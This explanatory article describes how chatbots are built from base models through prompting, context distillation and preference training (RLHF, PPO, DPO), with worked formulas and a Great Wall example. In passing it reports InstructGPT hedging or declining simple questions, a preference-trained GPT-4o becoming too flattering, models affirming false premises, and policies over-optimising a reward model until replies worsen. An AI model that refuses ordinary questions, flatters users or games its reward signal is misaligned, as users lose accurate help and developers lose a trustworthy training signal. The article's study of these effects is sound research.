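# How chatbots are trained with prompts and human preferences, and what the preference signal rewards

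## What do prompting and preference training each do to a language model?

The chatbots that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer to the public are large language models, programs that take in text and continue it one *token* (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text from the web and books. The result, called a *base model*, contains a great deal of information but is awkward to talk to. It becomes usable through prompting, which means giving it instructions and examples, and through further training, much of it on people's choices between replies. Training on these choices is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It builds people's preferences into the chatbot, and many researchers study how far those preferences coincide with what is true or sensible.

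### Base models continue text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, the base model from which OpenAI later made its first instruction-following models. GPT-3 has 175 billion *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model writes. OpenAI set them by running the model over about 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. At each point, the model gave a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

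Nothing in that procedure rewards answering a question. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the output, which The Decoder reprinted, was a list of similar requests to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is guessing how the text would go on "if this was text on a random webpage". The list is a good prediction because such a request could easily come from a set of writing exercises, where another exercise would follow.

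Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give more examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests. When asked a question about some Python code, it wrote four multiple-choice options, as on an exam paper. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this behaviour but did not hand-pick the outputs, and they noted that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. So the model often had the ability to answer, but users could not rely on it to do so.

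Later, larger base models behave the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a 2024 Meta model, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly wrote "George W. Bush", then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other later training, gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped.

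The web has accumulated a lot of chatbot output since 2020, and newer base models may have been trained on it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively uncontaminated, because nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama were trained on other models' writing. A recent base model may therefore write like an assistant more readily than GPT-3 did, and its behaviour is weaker evidence of what next-token prediction produces by itself.

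### Instructions and examples in the prompt

The *prompt* is all the text a model is given before it starts to write. Every prediction depends on that text, so changing it changes the output. Brown and colleagues used the term *in-context learning* for a model doing a task from an instruction or some examples in its prompt, and they compared three versions. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, which for GPT-3 was typically 10 to 100. For translation, a few-shot prompt might contain several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one English sentence without a translation. The most likely continuation is a French sentence. Prompting doesn't change GPT-3's weights, and the examples stop having an effect once they are removed from the prompt.

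Adding examples to the prompt could improve accuracy substantially. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues' model got 64.3% right with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, where they suspected that the questions or the expected style of answer were unfamiliar to the model, accuracy rose from 14.4% with an instruction alone to 41.5% with many examples. Examples of other questions don't contain the answers to the new ones, so the facts must have been in the weights already. The examples mostly showed the model what sort of text should come next.

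The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage. A model that merely continues text has no indication that the passage should end there, so it assigns some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank items and put several solved ones in the prompt, which raised accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. With only one solved item, accuracy fell to 72.5%, presumably because one example isn't enough to establish the pattern.

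Even with examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did little better than chance on tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learns anything new from a prompt or only recognises a task from training. They thought the answer depended on the task. Using a made-up word after seeing its definition looks like new learning, but a few dozen sentence pairs are too few to learn French from, so the ability to translate it must come from training.

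### Training that changes the weights

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the original training on different text. People write good replies to a range of prompts, and the model learns to predict those replies token by token, as it earlier learned to predict web pages. This changes the model's weights, so the effect carries into every later conversation without examples in the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains that a prompt gives the model evidence about which of the many kinds of text in its training data it is now continuing, whereas fine-tuning changes the probabilities it assigns to text in general.

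RLHF usually starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. That model writes several replies to the same prompt, and *raters*, often paid contractors, pick the better one or rank them all. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes any prompt and reply and produces a score estimating how much raters would like the reply. Then the chatbot model, which researchers call the *policy*, writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. No person needs to read the replies in this last stage. Human judgement affects it only through the reward model, which imitates the raters' earlier choices.

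Ouyang and colleagues used this recipe on GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human labels. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000, and the final stage 31,000, which had no human labels. Lambert stresses that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a particular reply one token at a time, while RLHF uses judgments that one whole reply is better than another. RLHF therefore also gives the model information about what to avoid.

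The InstructGPT experiments compared prompting with training. Raters preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF scored between the prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT. A good prompt closed part of the gap with very little work. The comparison is a little unfair to prompting, because the prompt was the winner of a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out openings on GPT-3, while the trained model relied on months of contractors' work. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap further.

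The training may teach a model new abilities or bring out ones it already had. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) leaned towards the second view. It described the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and pointed out that the process used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared the token probabilities of base models with those of their tuned versions, and found that tuning affected the first tokens of a reply much more than later ones. This is roughly what one would expect if tuning mainly helps the model start a reply in the right way.

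Lambert considers this "unlocking" view too narrow for current models. Developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and use far more computing for training after the base stage than they used to. He expects the view to eventually hold only when training after the base stage is light. He still describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability.

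By the time someone uses a chatbot, fine-tuning and RLHF have already changed its weights, and each conversation starts from a prompt. The prompt normally includes a *system prompt*, which contains instructions from the company or developer that the user usually doesn't see. When a chatbot writes something odd, the cause could be its training or its prompt.

### The Great Wall and the Moon

Suppose a user preparing a talk types, "I'm fairly sure the Great Wall of China can be seen from the Moon. Can you give me a line about it?" The claim is false. NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005) states that the Wall "certainly isn't visible from the Moon" and that the unaided eye generally cannot make it out even from low Earth orbit. Scientific American's *Is China's Great Wall Visible from Space?* traces the claim to a 1932 *Ripley's Believe It or Not!* cartoon, long before anyone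 could check it, and people still asked Neil Armstrong about it after he had been to the Moon. Text from the web will contain many repetitions of the claim and many corrections.

Consider two possible replies.

**Reply A:** "Of course! How about: 'The Great Wall of China is so immense that you can see it from the Moon, 230,000 miles away.'"

**Reply B:** "That's a popular myth, I'm afraid. No human structure is visible from the Moon. You could use the myth itself, though: 'People were saying you could see the Great Wall from the Moon decades before anyone had been there.'"

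The examples below show what three kinds of model might write. They are invented, as are replies A and B.

- **A bare base model** might carry on as the user: "It's for a school assembly, so nothing too technical. Also, does anyone know if you can see the pyramids? Thanks in advance!" The request reads like a forum post, and forum posts go on like that.
- **A prompted base model**, with a few sample exchanges between a person and a helpful assistant ahead of the request, would probably write a reply: "The Great Wall is the only man-made object visible from the Moon." If one of the samples showed the assistant correcting a mistake, something like B would become likelier. Left to run, the model might go on to write the person's next question as well. Askell and colleagues dealt with this by treating the label that opens the human's turn as the signal to stop.
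- **A preference-trained model** would write a finished reply in a friendly tone without needing any samples. It might be A or it might be B. Much depends on which sort of reply raters chose when a user had something wrong.

A preference-trained model could plausibly give Reply A. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. They suspected that the training data held too few prompts with false premises. Current chatbots very likely get the Great Wall right, if only because the correction is so famous. The Great Wall example is useful because the answer is not in dispute, but many similar requests have answers that are much harder to check.

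### What a choice between replies is evidence of

Raters can disagree about A and B. One believes the myth, finds B wrong and slightly rude, and picks A. Another knows better and picks B. A third doesn't know, doesn't look it up, and picks whichever sounds like the better line for a talk. The first rater's choice, and perhaps the third's, is recorded in the dataset as "A is better than B", and the reward model learns from it just as it would from an expert's careful judgment.

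On tasks where the reply should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%), so raters' choices, along with the demonstrations, evidently carried information about accuracy. But the choices also reflected more than accuracy. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and declined, for instance, to predict what a fast cannonball does to a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may have rewarded replies that only sounded humble.

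Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", meaning a stand-in for what developers actually want. A rater's choice is direct evidence only that one reply pleased or convinced that person more than the other did. Whether we can infer that the chosen reply is better depends on how able the rater is to judge, and how willing to check, a claim such as "the Great Wall can be seen from the Moon".

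## How far can a prompt alone make a usable assistant?

Raters can only choose between replies that a model has written, and a base model on its own seldom writes anything that looks like a reply. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic used a prompt to get a base model to write replies. How well this worked also matters for judging RLHF, because preference training shouldn't get credit for anything that a page of examples could have done.

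### Fourteen invented conversations

Askell and colleagues put 14 fictional conversations, totaling about 4,600 words, before whatever the user typed. In each one, a human asks for something and an assistant gives a polite, helpful and accurate answer. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much polishing, before the team had built any tests, so they can't have fitted the prompt to the tests. The conversations filled most of the 8,192 tokens the models could take in at once, leaving room for only about 1,500 more.

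The team tried the prompt on base models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. One test used about 200 pairs of replies. The researchers considered one reply in each pair more helpful, honest or harmless, and the model got the pair right if its probabilities favoured that reply. The prompt raised accuracy, especially in larger models. It even helped with harmful requests, although the assistant never refuses anything in the prompt's 14 conversations. Askell and colleagues attribute the larger models' gains to better in-context learning, which lets them pick up more of what the examples imply about how the assistant would behave.

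Toxic language showed a similar pattern. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones, and the prompt seemed to reverse this trend. But the toxicity scores came from an automatic detector and were easily skewed. Letting a model also write the human's next turn (typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!") lowered the score more than the prompt did. The researchers had to block those extra turns to get a useful measurement.

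Among the models trained further on Python code, the smallest wrote worse programs when the prompt's conversations were included, apparently because the extra text interfered, while the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models wrote better ones.

Contractors also chatted with pairs of prompted models and chose the better reply at each turn, about 6,000 times in all. The 200-million-weight model won only 16% of its comparisons with the 52-billion one, but the 13-billion model won 45%. Askell and colleagues didn't believe the two larger models were equally capable. They attributed the close result to the contractors having only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. If that is right, raters were already failing to notice real differences between models in 2021.

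A shorter prompt with a single conversation did nearly as well as the full prompt of 14 conversations. It won 44% of comparisons against the full prompt in the model with 13 billion weights, and 47% in the model with 52 billion. So most of the benefit probably came from showing the model any example of a conversation with an assistant. The team didn't include a model with no prompt, because it probably wouldn't have kept to the dialogue format.

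The prompt did not stop the models from making things up. Askell and colleagues doubted that any prompt would, because a prompt can only steer a model towards some blend of the text it has learned to imitate. That text includes many conversations with helpful people who can book a flight, so a model that imitates them may imply that it can too. To be honest about its abilities, the model would need to use information about what it can actually do, which good conversations between other people don't contain.

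### Moving the prompt into the weights

Fine-tuning a model on the 4,600-word prompt would avoid repeating it in every conversation, but it has a different effect from prompting. Askell and colleagues explain why with a counting example. If the prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, a base model will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list becomes very good at counting from 1, but it doesn't start its next piece of text with 64. It has learned that such lists are common, whereas the prompted model is responding to the list in its prompt.

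They wanted the second effect without the prompt, and called their method *context distillation*. It works like this:

1. Take a large set of ordinary text. They used half general training data and half questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange, with the answers labelled as the assistant's.
2. Put the 14 conversations in front of each piece of text and run the 52-billion-weight model over it. At every position, record the probabilities it gives to its 50 most likely next tokens, and lump all the other tokens together as a 51st option.
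3. Remove the conversations and run the model to be trained over the same text.
4. Adjust that model's weights until its probabilities without the prompt match the recorded ones.

The quantity that training reduces, the *loss*, is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is the text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training, with weights θ. D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At each position, it is the sum, over every possible next token, of the token's probability under p₀ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that token.

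In an invented example, the prompted model has a 70% chance of starting its reply about the Great Wall with "That's" and a 30% chance of starting with anything else. For the unprompted model, the chances are 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9), or about 1.03. If training moves the unprompted model to 60% and 40%, the divergence drops to about 0.02, and it reaches zero when the two models match. Context distillation trains the model on all the probabilities, so it also learns how likely the alternatives should be, which it wouldn't learn from the single human-written token used in ordinary fine-tuning.

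The distilled models performed about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests. Contractors slightly preferred the prompted models, choosing the distilled ones in about 46% of comparisons. The distilled models' advantage over plain fine-tuning on the prompt mostly disappeared once the researchers put a couple of sample conversations in the fine-tuned model's context.

### A prompted GPT-3 against InstructGPT

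Askell and colleagues compared prompts with each other, while Ouyang and colleagues compared a prompt with preference training. Raters preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time, on requests from customers whose data had not been used in training. The few-shot prompt had won a contest among the researchers because its replies scored highest on the reward model used to train InstructGPT, so the prompt had also been selected slightly for what raters like.

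Size didn't make up for the difference. Raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the few-shot-prompted GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The kind of training data matters. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, which consist largely of classification and short question answering. Raters put the resulting models about level with GPT-3 plus a good prompt, the product of two people each spending an hour writing prompts. InstructGPT beat the fine-tuned models 78% and 79% of the time. The examples were the wrong kind because OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, and the public collections contained little of either.

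The test favoured InstructGPT because customers had written the requests for earlier InstructGPT models, as plain instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly. The researchers therefore ran a second test on requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and InstructGPT still won comfortably. But they left the few-shot prompt out of that test because those requests were already in a form that suited GPT-3, so the 71% figure comes only from the requests that suited InstructGPT.

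### Is the rest only style?

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* is the best-known argument that tuning mostly teaches a model a style of speaking. Its researchers had a tuned model reply to 1,000 requests. At each position in a reply, they gave the base version the same request and the reply so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words like "However", "Thank", "cannot" and "Remember". Tokens that stated facts, such as the name of the smallest dog breed, were usually its first choice.

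These percentages understate the effect of tuning. At each step, the base model is given everything the tuned model has written so far, and that text can determine what comes next. After "That's a popular", either model will probably write "myth". After "Of course! How about:", either may well write the false line about the Moon. Only the opening differs, but it determines whether the user gets the correction. A "However" in the middle of a reply can matter just as much. The evidence is also thinner for preference training than for tuning in general. Of the three pairs of models that the researchers compared most closely, only one had a tuned model trained with RLHF. The tuned models in the other two had only supervised fine-tuning.

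The same researchers then built a prompt, URIAL, to test how much of this a base model could learn from context. It contains a short set of rules and three sample exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in total. The sample answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the replies from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the official tuned version, and Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for the version with RLHF. The smaller Llama 2 7B scored lower than its RLHF version, 4.33 against 4.47. Tuning also sometimes made answers worse. The tuned Mistral denied that Facebook had changed its name, while the prompted base model gave the new name.

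OpenAI's models judged answers that imitated the style of OpenAI's models, which may have made the prompt look more effective than it was. Humans agreed with the automatic judgements 87.8% of the time, but they may like that style too.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, a test in which each request has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores both replies from 1 to 10. These are some of their results:

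| Model | First reply: URIAL | First reply: tuned | Second reply: URIAL | Second reply: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on two models, both of which the original study had also used. On nearly all the others the tuned version was well ahead, especially on the second reply. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, the first-reply score with the prompt barely changed, while the tuned score rose by about 1.6 points. Either Meta's tuning had improved a great deal, or the newer base model had abilities that the prompt's three examples couldn't bring out. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but in either case tuning supplied something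 the prompt didn't.

Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from the settings used to choose each token rather than from its examples. The original study had always taken the most likely next token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no prompt, a later version of the Mistral base model already scored 6.61 on first replies, and URIAL raised this only to 7.00. Base models do much worse when the software samples tokens more freely, because one unlikely token can make the rest of the text worse. The tuned model scored about the same under all the settings, apparently because tuning had made bad continuations rare even when the software sampled freely.

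The examples conveyed more than tone. Sample answers without their questions worked almost as well as the full set. Pairing each question with another question's answer lowered the Mistral score to 5.04, below the score with no examples. Using answers from a different category of request, which had the wrong style as well as the wrong content, lowered it to 4.13.

Adding more examples helped only up to somewhere between 10 and 30. Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for Llama 3.1 8B and kept the best, which raised the first-reply score from 6.95 to 7.61. A fifth and sixth example raised it to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27. They picked these examples using MT-Bench questions, and the gains were less consistent on a second benchmark.

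The researchers compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same examples. On Mistral, the two methods did about equally well on first replies with up to 50 examples. On Llama, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. Fine-tuning did better on second replies. It improved them even though its examples were all single exchanges, whereas adding single exchanges to the prompt eventually made them worse than with no prompt. The model seems to copy the examples too closely. Putting two-turn examples in the prompt avoided this problem. With the best set, Llama's second replies scored 6.71, compared with 5.17 with no prompt, and Mistral's scored 6.31, compared with 5.68. Both were still about a point below the tuned versions.

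A short prompt can get a decent first answer out of a base model, and a developer with only a few dozen good examples may do better to put them in the prompt than to train on them. Once the user asks a follow-up, even the better prompts fall short of tuning. The original study says that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and models that act as agents. The base models tested all date from 2024 or earlier. With newer models, any chatbot output in the training data should make prompting work better, but the heavier later training that Lambert describes should widen the gap between prompting and tuning again.

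Some evidence supports a broader version of the "unlocking" view, in which RLHF selects among things the model could already write. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Small adjustments should produce this pattern, because a change of size δ raises the reward in proportion to δ but the divergence in proportion to δ². They noted that the policy seemed to change much as it would if one drew many replies from the starting model and kept the best. They also called the question of whether RLHF teaches new skills or brings out existing behaviours "perhaps ill-defined". This seems fair, since a reply that the starting model would write once in a thousand tries is in some sense already there,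 even though users would almost never see it.

### Using prompts and preference training together

Developers can combine a prompt with preference training. When Bai and colleagues began their project, the only assistant available was a 52-billion-weight model with Askell and colleagues' prompt distilled into it. Crowdworkers talked to it and chose between two replies at each turn, which produced the first 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness. Bai and colleagues then started RLHF from the same model, without first training it on human-written demonstrations.

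The first raters could therefore choose only among the kinds of reply that a prompted model tends to write. If the model had always agreed with users about the Great Wall, no rater could have picked a correction, and the reward model would have had no example of one. Later rounds used replies from models trained with RLHF, so the influence of those 14 conversations presumably faded, though nobody seems to have measured how quickly.

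Bai and colleagues also used prompting to get more requests to train on. They showed a large model about ten good human requests and had it write more like them. This gave them 369,000 requests to add to the 137,000 from crowdworkers' conversations. RLHF training was about as efficient on the generated requests as on the human ones.

A system prompt can steer a trained model, probably better than it could steer the base model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, URIAL's examples made a clear difference to a base model's scores, but its written rules did not. Preference-trained models respond more to plain instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues told models to answer "I have no comment" if they weren't sure, InstructGPT tended to do so, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood. InstructGPT also wrote about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Developers can change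 such instructions in minutes without retraining the model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when GPT-4o had become too flattering.

### Does RLHF damage in-context learning?

Bai and colleagues tested whether preference training (RLHF) makes models worse at learning from their prompts, which would make prompting less useful. They used seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading, with and without solved examples in the prompt. RLHF lowered the scores of small models. It raised the scores of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt had no examples, and left them about the same when it had some. RLHF and examples may partly serve the same purpose, which is to make clear that the text calls for an answer, so a model that already treats a question as something to answer gains less from examples.

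TriviaQA was an exception, and even the large models did not improve on it. The benchmarks also mostly test whether a model can recognise a familiar task, so they provide little evidence of whether it can still learn something new from its prompt, such as an invented word.

RLHF modestly improved the models' programming, but a base code model with a couple of sample programs in its prompt did slightly better than the RLHF version. Bai and colleagues also put faulty code in the prompt, which usually makes a model write worse code. The RLHF models did no better than the base models in that test, so training them to be helpful had not taught them to ignore a bad example.

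## How do human choices become a training signal?

Ouyang and colleagues documented in detail how raters' choices ended up in InstructGPT's weights.

### Demonstrations and rankings

The researchers needed prompts before they could collect anything else. Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so the contractors made up their own for the earliest version of InstructGPT. Customers then tried that version on OpenAI's website, and their requests supplied most of the prompts for the later stages. Ouyang and colleagues give these figures for the training data:

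| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written reply |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 replies |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first figure overstates the variety of the demonstrations, because the researchers built several prompts from a single instruction by pairing it with different examples. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers'. The model trained on them 16 times. After the first pass it got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, but human ratings and reward-model scores kept improving. The researchers used the reward model to pick the final supervised version, so raters' choices had some influence before reinforcement learning began.

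For the rankings, a contractor read one prompt and put several replies in order. Ranking four replies yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so a contractor can supply many comparisons after reading a prompt once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier experiment whose method InstructGPT followed, had asked people to pick the best of four replies for the same reason. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt at once.

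*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that raters could prefer a small model trained on human choices to a much larger one, two years before the smallest InstructGPT beat the full-sized GPT-3. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-weight model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. These experiments measured what raters liked, so they don't show that the small models knew as much as the large ones.

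### From choices to scores

InstructGPT's reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced, so it produced a score instead of probabilities for the next token. It had 6 billion weights even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a larger one could be unstable.

Raters supply an order and no numbers. To get from one to the other, developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each reply has a score r and that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one reply over the other:

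P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and larger gaps bring the probability closer to 100%.

Suppose a reward model gives Reply A, which repeats the myth about the Great Wall, a score of 1.2, and Reply B, which corrects it, a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%. The loss for each comparison is

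loss = −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, and unexpected choices have more effect. Here, a choice of B affects the gap almost three times as strongly as a choice of A.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of replies to the same prompt. Adding 100 to both scores would not change it, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale until the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero. We also can't tell from these comparisons whether a good reply about the Great Wall deserves a higher score than a good poem.

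When many people judge the same pair, the average loss is lowest if the predicted probability equals the share who chose A. A gap of 1 between the two replies' scores therefore means that 73% of raters chose A, and a gap of 2.9 means that about 95% did. The gap reflects how consistently people choose one reply, which can differ from how much better that reply is. A clumsy sentence that everyone notices may produce a larger gap than a serious factual error that few raters catch.

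InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In an experiment that split the contractors into groups, reward models trained on some groups' choices predicted those groups' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the other groups' choices with 69.6% accuracy. Both accuracies are close to the contractors' rate of agreement, so much of the models' error probably reflects disagreement among people.

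### Raising the score without moving too far

The next step is to make the policy write replies that score highly. The usual objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply, π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model. The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a larger β increases it. In practice, the software subtracts β · ln(π/π_ref) from the score of each reply. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a reply, that reply's score drops by 2.3β.

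Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on one kind of reply and to keep its output similar to the text used to train the reward model.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Each reply's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose A and B are the only possible replies, and the starting model writes each half the time. With the scores above and β at 1, the ideal policy writes A 73% of the time, as often as raters are predicted to choose it. It writes A 88% of the time with β at 0.5, and over 99.99% of the time with β at 0.1. A small β can make the policy almost certain to write a reply that only a modest majority of raters would choose. A reply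 with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its score, which fits the view that RLHF selects among replies the model could already write.

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real chatbot, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply. Training approximates it and may stop well before reaching it. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually under 0.1, and they suspected they could have done without it. How long they trained probably mattered more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and varied β. At any distance from the starting model, the policy's quality was about the same regardless of β, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warned that this result might depend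 heavily on their other settings.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made their models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising β lowered the reward and never fully restored the test scores. Mixing in some of the original next-token training on ordinary text worked better. It recovered much of the lost performance, though the models still scored below GPT-3 on some tests.

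### PPO, best-of-N and direct preference optimisation

InstructGPT's policy learned through *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Another network, the *value function*, estimates the expected score. PPO makes a reply's tokens more likely if the reply's score, after the KL penalty, was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. The updated policy then writes new replies, and the cycle repeats.

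The reward model scores only finished replies, so the score for Reply B doesn't directly show which sentence affected it. PPO estimates this from many replies. As training changes the policy, the reward model increasingly scores text unlike anything the raters judged.

*Best-of-N* uses the same reward model but doesn't change the policy's weights. The model generates N replies to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The divergence from the starting model depends only on N and equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 replies and only about 10 for 60,000. The method is simple and needs no reinforcement learning, but each answer takes N times as much computation to generate. Gao and colleagues found that PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did for a similar improvement. With both methods, raising the reward model's score eventually made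 the replies worse, as scored by the large model used as judge.

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues got there by rearranging the exact solution above:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

Any policy can therefore be treated as the ideal policy for some reward, and that reward is higher for replies the policy has made likelier than the starting model did. Z(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

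loss = −ln σ( β · ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β · ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

At the start, the policy and the starting model are identical, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Training makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest updates for pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model's writing could become incoherent.

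With β at 0.1, a predicted preference of 73% requires the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected reply's to grow about 22,000-fold. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes per token can multiply into a change this large. If the chosen reply has 50 tokens and accounts for the whole change, each token has to become only about 22% more likely on average.

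Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. DPO controlled the sentiment of the models' writing better than PPO did, and matched or beat earlier methods on summaries and single-turn dialogue. It learns from a fixed set of replies and doesn't write new ones during training, so it works best if those replies resemble the starting model's own. If they came from another model, the researchers suggest first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen replies.

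Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare replies from models trained with DPO and similar methods against human-written answers. As the trained models moved away from the starting model, their win rates followed the same type of curve that Gao and colleagues had found with PPO.

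### Conversations with several turns

Most chats have more than one request and reply. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers pick the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For training, the prompt in each comparison is the whole conversation up to that point, so a long chat becomes several examples with increasingly long prompts.

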